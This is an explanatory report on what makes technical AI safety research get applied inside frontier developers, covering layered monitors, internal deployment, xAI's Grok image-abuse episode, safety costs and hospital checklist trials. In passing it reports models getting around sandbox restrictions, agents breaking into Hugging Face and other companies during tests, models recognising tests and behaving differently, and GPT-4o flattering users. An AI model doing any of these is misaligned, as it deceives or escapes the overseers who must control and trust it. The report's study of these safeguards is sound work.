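# Institutional conditions that make technical AI safety research effective

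## What it means for safety research to be applied

Technical AI safety research produces methods or findings for making AI systems less likely to cause harm. Policy research, which studies what governments and companies should require, is a separate field. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes the same distinction. It groups technical work into assessing risks, developing safer systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 9,439 papers on generative AI written by five leading AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178, or about one in eight, are on safety and reliability.

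Publishing a safety method or finding protects nobody until someone applies it, meaning that they use it in a real system or a real decision. For the most capable AI, the few organisations able to do this are mainly the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. An institutional condition is a lasting feature of such an organisation, or of its surroundings, that changes whether it applies safety research, such as who may stop a release or whether the safety team has enough computing power to run its tests. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues think such features matter because they believe existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A simpler rival explanation for non-use is that many methods cost too much or do not work well enough yet.

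### What the research produces

Tests for dangerous abilities are one product of applied safety research. Evaluators give a model tasks that would matter to an attacker, such as breaking into a computer network, and score the results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, notes that companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they make decisions about releasing models. In 2025, several developers could not rule out from pre-release tests that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, which are measures to prevent or limit harm.

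A filter is one such safeguard: software beside the model that checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. (Another sort of filter works much earlier, removing dangerous material from the data before training.)

A monitor tracks what a model does as it works and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Monitors matter most for AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on a computer with little human oversight. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitor built in layers. The first layer is a set of probes that read signals inside the running model, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and further automated investigation, and finally people who respond. Developers combine monitoring with other methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring of training and internal use, and adversarial auditing,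 a form of stress test.

Applying safety research requires different work from an organisation depending on whether the research produces a filter, a test or a monitor. A filter, once installed, blocks a request whether or not anyone is watching. A test only produces a result, which changes nothing unless someone with a say over the release takes it seriously. A monitor that alerts people needs someone available every day to respond to its alerts.

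### From training to release

Bengio, Clare and colleagues divide AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train a model on that data, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and with rewards for the outputs they want. They then combine the model with other software (a chat interface, web access, filters), deploy the resulting system, and keep monitoring and updating it.

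Where a method falls in this sequence affects how easily a developer can adopt it. Researchers who want to remove dangerous material from the training data have to persuade their colleagues before pre-training begins, because afterwards the model has already learned from that material. Developers can add a filter on requests much later.

Deployment usually starts inside the company, before any public release. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this excludes models that do safety-critical work inside the company but are also sold to customers. It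 counts any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The wider definition is more useful for questions of application, because an agent with access to the training code needs monitoring whether or not customers can buy the same agent.

Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that make them, because a developer gains most by automating the work of its own researchers. This automation is now well under way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, on tasks that can include a few days' worth of skilled work. People still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised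 model (one with aims its developers did not intend, or one that an attacker has tampered with) could plant vulnerabilities in code or poison the training data of its successors. A developer that applies safeguards only at public release would leave its internal use unprotected against these risks.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, assigns safeguards to three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. During external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

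### The steps from result to effect

Between a research result and a reduction in harm lie at least six steps.

1. The right people know of the method. These include the engineers who run training and the managers who approve releases, who may not read safety papers.
2. Someone makes it work on the current model. Published results often come from older or smaller models, in tidier conditions.
3. Someone with the authority to do so decides to use it, and accepts the cost.
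4. It covers all the relevant systems, including training runs and internal tools as well as the public product.
5. Staff keep it running as models, traffic and software change.
6. Someone acts on its warnings.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concerns a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company had tests and controls in place, and it began with limited, monitored use by its own staff. The model then behaved in unwanted ways that the tests had not captured, including getting around restrictions on its environment. Many safety controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time, but here each action could look acceptable while the whole sequence produced a result nobody would have approved. People knew of the older methods and used them, but those methods did not suit this new kind of model.

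OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to keep following its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can halt it. Staff then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed low in severity, so it restored limited access. This account comes from OpenAI and gives no rates, so it is better evidence that the steps happened than of how well the monitor works. When the monitor halts a session, the user examines it and may let the work continue. This is sensible where false alarms are common, but it leaves the decision to someone who presumably wants the job finished.

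Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that the risk resulting from a worrying discovery depends in large part on the company's processes for identifying and responding to it. One company might escalate the finding quickly, while another might play it down to concentrate on other priorities. Faster shutdown systems help with only part of the response. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI can now stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, but that figure doesn't include the time taken to decide to give the order.

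### Published, adopted, effective

A safety method is published when a paper or policy describes it, adopted when it is in use on a real system, and effective when it reduces harm there. People often confuse these three claims, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of developers' published policies on severe risks, makes a distinction that helps explain the gap between the first two. In an adoption problem, companies don't use mature practices that already exist, whereas in an innovation problem there may be no mature practice to adopt. The study tentatively classes weaknesses in how companies govern risk as adoption problems, and weaknesses in how they analyse it as innovation problems. If that is right, the institutional explanation is correct for some practices and the immature-methods explanation for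 others. But the study scores written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

It is harder to tell from outside whether adopted research is effective. In March 2026 OpenAI disclosed a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The monitor had also flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. These results are good evidence that the monitor was adopted but much weaker evidence that it was effective, because employees can report only what they notice, and there would be no top-level alerts whether serious misbehaviour was absent or the monitor was missing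 it.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, which by November covered most internal and external uses, including all internal uses involving tools. The change followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

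Bengio, Clare and colleagues judge that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of risk management practices remains limited across the field, partly because there is little incident reporting. To improve the evidence on internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose which safeguards they have in place, how they have tried to defeat those safeguards, who has access to the models, how much of the models' changes human experts review, and what they plan to do when they see worrying behaviour.

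### A worked example

Some invented numbers show why the steps matter together. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful acts it sees, but sees only 60% of the activity. Staff read 70% of its alerts in time, and 80% of those lead to action that stops the harm. The share of harmful acts stopped is then

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30,

or about 30%, for a monitor that a paper could accurately describe as 90% effective. Improving one step at a time gives the following.

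| Change to the invented system | Harmful acts stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| The monitor catches 99% of the harmful acts it sees | 33% |
| Every alert that staff read in time leads to action | 38% |
| Staff read every alert in time | 43% |
| The monitor covers all activity | 50% |

The factors are multiplied together, so the lowest one has the most room to raise the product. Detection at 90% can rise by a factor of at most 1.11 (1/0.9), and coverage at 60% by at most 1.67 (1/0.6). A research team that spends a year cutting missed detections from 10% to 1% has done something difficult, but at this company it raises the product by three percentage points.

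Adding a second monitor does not solve the problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe defence in depth, which means layering independent safeguards so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm. Suppose the second monitor also catches 90% and its misses are unrelated to the first one's. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so they catch 99%, as in the table's 99% case. If both watch the same 60% of activity and the same people read both sets of alerts, the company still stops only 33% of harmful acts.

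This assumes that the steps are independent, and in a real company they may well not be. Harmful acts might be more common in unmonitored activity. If they were twice as frequent there, the monitored part would contain only 43% of them, and the share stopped would fall from 30% to about 22%. The number of alerts staff can read is also limited. Extending coverage from 60% to 100% produces two thirds more alerts, and if staff were already reading as many as they could, the share they read in time would drop from 70% to 42%. The company would be back to stopping 30% of harmful acts until it found more readers. Dependence can also help, because staff who open the most alarming alerts first will stop more of the serious harm than the average suggests.

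The example also partly supports the rival view, because a monitor that catches 5% of harmful acts will stop at most 5% of them, however well the company runs it. Some current methods have serious weaknesses. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite a competition that found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use, and they report that some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

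### The conditions and the steps they should secure

The institutional conditions that researchers and regulators most often propose each bear on particular steps.

- Standardised risk management, a fixed routine for finding, measuring and treating risks, should make the decision to use a method a matter of course and extend it to every relevant system.
- Decision rights, the settled answer to who may approve, delay, stop or override a step such as a release, should ensure that somebody can decide to use a method and can act on its warnings.
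- Staff, computing power and access to models should let safety teams make a method work on the current model, keep it running and read its alerts.
- Documentation, the written record of tests, limits, safeguards and incidents, should bring the method and its results to the people who need to know of them.
- Organisational security, the protection of models, code, computers and safeguards against outsiders, insiders and the company's own AI agents, should stop anyone from moving a model beyond a safeguard's coverage or switching the safeguard off.
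- Safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that decide how much weight people give to safety when it competes with other goals, should make it likely that staff raise warnings and that managers act on them.
- Laws, outside auditors and courts should give a company reasons to adopt a method that it would otherwise skip, and give others a way to check that it is running.

Comparing organisations that have the same method at the same price would test whether institutional conditions matter in practice. Their results should differ widely if the conditions matter, but should be much the same if, as the rival view holds, cost and immature methods explain most non-use.

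## Safety methods that existed and were not used

Most of the case for institutional conditions comes from incidents in which a company could have used a safeguard and didn't. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. When the incident happened, a method existed that would have prevented the harm or greatly reduced it.
2. The developer had not applied the method, or had applied it to only some of its systems.
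3. The reason lay in the organisation. Perhaps nobody assessed the risk, or the people who did had no say over the launch.

The conclusion that a better-organised company would have prevented the harm depends on three premises: a safety method worked, the company could afford it, and organisational problems kept it from being used. If no method worked, the remedy is more research. If a method worked but cost too much, a cheaper version would probably help more than a reorganisation. The organisational premise is the hardest to establish, because outsiders can see that a safeguard is missing but rarely see how the decision to leave it out was made.

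### Expert judgement in the Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues wrote the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* around a two-day meeting in Singapore that May. Its three lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. A 14-member steering committee and the other participants commented on drafts over several rounds. Contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and government safety institutes.

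The group endorses the first two premises, but more firmly in the executive summary than in the chapter on building safer systems. In the chapter, they write that some recent incidents were likely preventable with established methods, and they name four: prompting (standing instructions to the model), fine-tuning (further training on examples), red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and monitoring. In the executive summary, they write "many" instead of "some" and omit "likely".

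The cautious version is safer to rely on, but both versions are expert judgement rather than a measured rate. Measuring a rate would require a list of incidents, an agreed definition of "preventable", and a count of the incidents that meet it. Hindsight is also a problem, since after an incident it is easy to name the test that would have caught it and forget the many others that seemed just as worthwhile beforehand. The judgement is more credible because it comes from an agenda for new research, and people writing such agendas have little reason to exaggerate what older methods could have done.

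They are more tentative about the organisational premise. They hold that most safety failures stem partly from problems in how companies identify and address risks. But they list the internal processes that leave safeguards absent or insufficient as a research priority, so they regard the explanation as unfinished. They suggest work on safety systems inside companies, on auditing models under time pressure, and on ways to make company practice visible from outside.

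Their judgement is most specific on child safety and image-based abuse, where they write that the science is comparatively mature and the main constraints are standardisation, adoption, and safeguards that people can't easily remove. Making safeguards hard to remove is partly a technical problem, but it mostly concerns models that anyone can download and alter. A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can't use that problem as an excuse.

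### Grok and the sexualised images of 2025–26

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. People can use Grok through its own app and website, through a chat window inside the social network X, or by tagging the @Grok account in a public conversation on X, where it replies for everyone to see. In late December 2025, users found that they could ask it to undress people in photographs. The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the result of an investigation under Canada's federal privacy law for businesses.

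@Grok had been able to edit images since spring 2025, and a new model that July preserved a person's likeness better. In December xAI made the tool much easier to reach by adding a button to images across X, including images that other people had posted.

| Date | What the companies did |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | xAI added the "Edit Image" button |
| 28 December | Both companies began investigating, and X started its crisis protocol and searches for offending posts |
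| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocked @Grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people, and limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers |
| 14 January | xAI extended the block to the chat window in X and to the separate app and website |
| 16 and 22 January | X issued stricter guidelines on unwanted sexual content |
| March | X updated its privacy assessment to cover the image model in use since July 2025 |

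Press reports put the number of sexualised images at about 1.8 million by 8 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated roughly 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 showing children. The Commissioner took no position on the number but concluded that such images were present, and the companies did not deny this.

xAI told the Commissioner that Grok already had filters on requests and outputs, some of which checked for keywords such as "child", along with content moderation and lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Its terms of use banned pornographic depictions of real people. These measures were poorly matched to the tool. A fingerprint list only matches images already catalogued, so it can't detect one that Grok has just made. Keyword checks fail when users choose innocent-sounding words, which the companies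 said had happened. On 8 January, xAI added a block aimed at the harmful result itself, sexualised images of identifiable people.

The companies had also not properly assessed the risk. In its privacy assessment, xAI noted that someone could use the model to make images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its existing safeguards, xAI relied on limiting how many requests people could make without logging in, and it rated the occasional sexualised deepfake (a realistic fake image of a real person) a "low" risk. The Commissioner found that xAI had not considered that large numbers of users might do this at once. xAI also had not assessed @Grok separately, reasoning that the account processed no new data and only gave people another way to reach existing features. It overlooked the difference between an image that one user sees and an image posted automatically into a public conversation.

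#### Did a working method exist?

Methods for blocking requests to undress people or to make child abuse material largely existed already. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that most closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) from reputable developers refuse such requests. xAI installed its own block within 11 days of noticing the problem.

The block seems to have had a sizeable effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) compares samples of images that @Grok made before and after the block. Around half of the 20,000 images sampled from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. Minimal attire is a broader category than abuse. xAI had also restricted @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers in the same week, so the fall can't all be attributed to the block. X reported that violations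 fell by about half, but the Commissioner pointed out that it hadn't given the starting total.

AI Forensics found that Grok's separate website and app could still produce far more explicit images than Grok on X. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) recounts that nine Reuters journalists ran dozens of prompts after the announced fixes and found that the basic pattern of abuse remained. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), reporting on a *Wired* investigation, described dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician that were still accessible on Grok's website, as well as public guides to getting around the restrictions. So the available methods could probably have prevented a large part of the harm, but there is no good evidence that they could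 have prevented all of it.

#### Did the company fail to apply it?

The easiest premise to support is that safety methods existed and were not used. xAI protected the public @Grok account six days before it gave the other two routes the same protection. According to the 14 January announcement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers.

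Reporting abuse to the authorities is another existing safeguard, and sending complete reports requires no advance in computer science. xAI sends tips about AI-made child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. But the center has said that xAI almost always omits key information, which makes more than 90% of its referrals useless (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

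#### Was the organisation the reason?

There are three accounts of why this happened.

The Commissioner mainly blames poor preparation. The Commissioner found that, with forethought, the companies could have offered an image editor with better safeguards "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits", and could likely have prevented the harmful images. If so, neither cost nor immature methods explains much of why the companies did not use those safeguards. However, the finding was one part of a legal test, and the Commissioner reached it by reasoning about what a better assessment would have caught, not by pricing an alternative product.

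Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, in November 2026. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports Virginia's allegation that Musk and colleagues removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to win users for a lagging product. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports a similar claim in a January class action, that xAI knew of the danger and chose to profit from it. No court had ruled on the states' claims by the end of November.

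*Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the company, in its reply to the states, blamed users who it said had broken its terms of service and worked aggressively to get round its safeguards. The company also said it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. It had told the Commissioner much the same, and had rejected a recommendation to suspend the image tool until it could show that its safeguards were sufficient. It did commit to annual outside audits and regular checks for deepfakes.

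The company's account is the weakest of the three explanations. Some users were trying to defeat the filters, but every developer of an image generator has such users, and xAI had foreseen them in its own assessment. The public evidence does little to decide between the other two accounts. Harrison Dupré writes that Musk first responded to the images by laughing and praised the growth in X's users during the wave. This fits the states' account but doesn't prove that anyone planned it.

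Carelessness and deliberate choice are both organisational causes, but they call for different remedies. A company that overlooked the risk needs a better routine for assessing new features. If executives saw the risk and went ahead anyway to gain users, they would have ignored a better assessment too, and the remedy has to come from someone who can overrule them.

### Which methods developers use

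One company's conduct is weak evidence about the industry, and some methods are used much more widely than others. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* found that companies relied partly on tests for dangerous abilities, and by July Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues called tests of model capabilities almost ubiquitous. They were much less positive about methods that examine the company as well as the model.

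| Method | Use in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of capabilities | Almost universal, but with very uneven rigour | Immature method |
| Refusing to undress people, in closed models | Most reputable developers | Adoption |
| The same refusals, in models that anyone can download | No effective version | Immature method |
| Monitoring of AI agents inside the company | Most internal uses at OpenAI by November | Both |
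| Watermarks and labels for AI-made images | Held back by a lack of common standards | Adoption |
| Secure access for outside evaluators | Less than is technically possible | Mostly adoption |
| Structured risk analysis of the kind used in nuclear safety | Not yet wide | Mostly adoption |
| Audits of a company's safety organisation | Uncommon | Adoption |

The last column is partly interpretation. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues name standards and adoption as the barrier for watermarks. For structured risk analysis, they note only that other industries use it and AI developers mostly don't yet. That suggests adoption is the barrier there too, although a technique designed for reactors may need a lot of work before it suits a general-purpose model.

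Developers have tended to adopt methods they can run on a model themselves, while methods that let outsiders inspect the company have spread more slowly. This roughly fits the institutional explanation, but it would also be expected if auditing an AI company is newer and harder than testing a model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call AI evaluation as a whole an immature field.

The testing described as "almost universal" also varies widely in rigour. A developer counts as testing its model whether it runs one public benchmark the night before release or spends weeks trying to draw out the model's worst behaviour. Rigour matters because a model may behave worse than anything testers find. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI's testers reportedly missed how excessively an updated version of GPT-4o flattered its users.

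### Safeguards missing inside the companies

Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, said at a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026 that models inside AI companies have often not gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought that running models without their cybersecurity safeguards was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but did not identify a specific one.

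OpenAI said it intentionally left safeguards off during the July test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that when its Claude models hacked three companies during testing, they were running without the monitoring and classifiers (automatic filters) it uses on public versions.

Some safety methods go unused during testing for a good reason. A model that refuses to write an attack will do badly on a test of hacking ability, and the developer may conclude that it is harmless when it has only been trained to refuse. Some researchers therefore test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the trained refusals, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe this as a way to stop evaluations underestimating the risk. A filter that blocks hacking would distort the measurement in the same way.

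The same argument is much weaker for monitoring. A monitor can alert a human when an agent leaves its test environment without lowering the agent's score on the test. If anything, a model with its refusals removed needs closer monitoring than the public version, so it is hard to see a technical reason for switching off monitoring along with the filters. A more ordinary explanation is that the company designed its safeguards around customers and treated testing as a separate activity.

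However, OpenAI's case doesn't fit that explanation neatly. Gioino reports that the company had some monitoring, but that it failed to flag what the company's agents were doing. Chan also said that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable". Both points support the view that methods are immature.

The word "often" also calls for caution. Chan and Manning gave no count of how many internal models run without which safeguards, and the admissions come from two companies and concern tests, which are a special kind of internal use. In a separate 2026 review, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover some of its training runs, and OpenAI then extended its coverage. This at least confirms that gaps existed outside the July test and that OpenAI could close one after someone pointed it out.

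### The cost of using a method

Safeguards cost money, slow products down and annoy customers. A company might reasonably decide that a particular one isn't worth it, so the organisational explanation may not account for every safeguard that went unused.

AI researchers call this cost the alignment tax or safety tax. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, helped popularise the idea in a 2019 talk, where he described it as the extra cost of building an AI that does what people intend over building one that doesn't. He said that researchers can reduce the tax through technical work, or society can find ways to get developers to accept it. The second approach is close to what institutional conditions are supposed to achieve.

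The term "alignment tax" took on a more measurable meaning in 2022, when Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train a language model to follow instructions. Users preferred the trained model, but it did worse on some standard language tests. Mixing some of the original training material back in recovered much of the lost performance.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, a more recent example, are filters that check requests and answers for help with weapons such as biological agents. In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Running them took 23.7% more computing power, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version that adds about 1% to the computation required and wrongly refuses about 0.05%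 of requests.

For a developer that spends €100 million a year on running a model, the extra cost would fall from €23.7 million to about €1 million. Wrongful refusals would fall from 380 to about 50 per 100,000 ordinary requests. A manager could sensibly reject the first version and accept the second without any change in the organisation. This is the best argument for the cost explanation, because it suggests that a year of engineering may increase adoption more than any new committee would.

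The cost of computing power probably explains little about the Grok case. According to Clubic, SpaceX estimated its legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market listing papers. That sum would pay for a filter on about €1.9 billion of computing at an overhead of 23.7%, or on €46 billion at 1%. Filters for images may cost more than filters for text, but they would have to cost far more to change this conclusion.

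Lost customers are a more serious cost. The Record reports that Grok's user base grew rapidly in December 2025 as people discovered what it would do. According to the states, the company was protecting that growth. Competition strengthens the temptation to leave safeguards out, because a developer that refuses a request may lose the user to one that doesn't. The cost explanation overlaps here with the organisational one, because somebody has to decide how much harm to the people in the photographs to accept in exchange for new users. Those people aren't customers and don't appear in the growth figures, and an organisation that ignores the harm to them will judge almost any safeguard too expensive.

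### Methods that are not ready

The other possible explanation is that the methods don't work well enough to adopt. This explanation is strong for severe risks from the most capable models, and much of the evidence for it comes from safety researchers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that established evaluation methods can't give high-confidence estimates of what a model might do at its worst, and that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability. Attackers also keep finding ways past the filters on public systems.

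Some tests may be losing their value as models improve. When Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often said that it recognised a test. It did so often enough that Apollo concluded its results could not offer reliable evidence of the model's real alignment. Anthropic would have lost little information about the model's safety by skipping Apollo's tests. Using an unreliable test could also do harm, if a good score leads managers to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

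Models that anyone can download now trail the best closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months, and whoever downloads one can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot fix this after release by changing its staffing or who has authority, though these could affect whether it releases the weights.

The argument that AI safety is too immature to apply is weaker for the incidents where people have made it least often. Refusing requests to undress strangers in images is an old and fairly well-understood task, and an imperfect filter can still prevent a lot of harm when most users are casual and acting on impulse. The argument is much stronger for an agent that works alone for days and may be able to detect when it is being monitored. Because maturity varies by method, a general claim that AI safety is too immature to apply is not very useful.

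### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A missing safeguard looks the same from outside whichever explanation is correct. Several other kinds of evidence could help.

- **How quickly the safeguard appears under pressure.** xAI blocked the worst requests to @Grok within 11 days, without waiting for new research, which makes immaturity an unlikely explanation for that block's earlier absence. Speed is less informative about cost. Public outrage and investigations raise the price of doing nothing, so a company that had rejected a safeguard on cost might change its mind just as fast.
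- **What the company wrote down beforehand.** A memo that priced a safeguard and rejected it would support the cost explanation. Failed trials of the safeguard would support immaturity. xAI's privacy assessment, with its "low" rating, suggests that the company never properly considered the question. The lawsuits may bring out more documents of this kind, and they could show whether anyone proposed a stronger block before the launch.
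- **What happens when the price falls.** If developers adopt a filter soon after its cost drops from 24% to 1% of computing power, cost was probably the obstacle. If a method is cheap, works well and still goes unused for years, something else is wrong.
- **How well the safeguard works once it is in place.** The Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended annual independent audits of Grok's safeguards, with statistics on their effectiveness. Poor results after a serious effort would lend some support to the company's claim that determined users are the problem.

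None of these would give an overall rate. To estimate one, researchers could sample incidents and ask experts to judge, from the information available before each incident, which methods existed, what they cost and whether the developer knew of them. Ideally, the experts would also review some launches that went well, without knowing which were which, because hindsight would otherwise make nearly every incident look preventable.

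Comparing several organisations that have the same method would be better still, but this is seldom possible with AI developers, because each builds its own safeguards and keeps most of the results private. Medical trials that gave many hospitals the same safety method come closer.

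## How the same safety method gave different results in different hospitals

Two safety methods, a checklist for surgery and a method for preventing catheter infections, have each been studied in many hospitals. For each, an early study reported a large improvement, but a later study in other hospitals found little improvement, or none that could confidently be credited to the method. Both methods were fairly cheap and ready to use, so cost is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

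### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are about the patient, such as identity, allergies and whether someone has given antibiotics within the last hour. Others are about the team, such as having members introduce themselves and having the surgeon go over the critical steps and expected blood loss.

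*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, with 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Each hospital had a local investigator in charge, management support and a full-time data collector. The lead researchers visited every site. Before each hospital started using the checklist, they told its local investigator where it was falling short.

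Ontario instead relied on public reporting, requiring hospitals from July 2010 to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before adoption with about 106,000 afterwards, at 101 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have helped a little, but the data rule out anything like the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

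Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* summarises three objections from Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the eight-hospital study: there may have been too few operations, the cases may have been too simple, and three months may have been too soon to look. The second objection has some force, because about 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. But even among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not significant either. The other two objections are weaker. More than 200,000 operations are enough to detect a halving of deaths, and Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods. Haynes and colleagues also started counting in the first week of use.

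### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

A central venous catheter is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein, with its tip near the heart. It can let bacteria directly into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes Keystone, a programme that promoted five practices in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan: washing hands, covering the patient and staff with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin, and removing catheters that patients no longer need. Units used a checklist and a supply cart, and colleagues stopped anyone who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Within 18 months, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

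England then tried to repeat this in more than 200 units from 2009 to 2011, in a programme called Matching Michigan. Bion, Richardson and Hibbert (2013) evaluated it in *'Matching Michigan'*. The units joined in four groups at different times, so the researchers could compare units already in the programme with those still waiting.

| Study | Where | Outcome | Before | After | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
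| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals | Deaths after surgery | 1.5% | 0.8% | None |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals | Deaths after surgery | 0.71% | 0.65% | None |
| Pronovost and colleagues | 103 intensive care units | Infections per 1,000 catheter days | 7.7 | 1.4 | None |
| Bion and colleagues | 215 adult intensive care units | Infections per 1,000 catheter days | 3.7 (first group) | 1.48 | Units waiting to join |

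England matched Michigan's final rate, but units still waiting to join the programme improved as fast as those taking part, and each new group started at roughly the rate the previous group had reached. Infections caught outside intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell just as quickly. Julian Bion, the programme's clinical lead, called the outcome "a very impressive result", according to Infection Control Today, but he and his colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider trend.

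If the English researchers had used Michigan's design, they would have seen a 60% fall with nothing to compare it to, and quite possibly would have credited the programme with all of it.

### How Michigan's programme may have worked

*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) gives six reasons for the Keystone programme's success, most of them social. It calls the popular explanation, a simple checklist, a myth.

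1. Units joined because others were joining, and staying out began to look bad. The programme eventually covered 85% of the state's intensive care beds.
2. Regular calls and two-day meetings turned the units into a community, whose members talked openly about problems such as colleagues who refused to follow the practices.
3. Staff stopped seeing infections as an unavoidable part of intensive care. The organisers told them about Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection, and showed them how widely infection rates varied between units.
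4. The programme combined several tools that worked in different ways, some on the insertion of catheters and some on teamwork.
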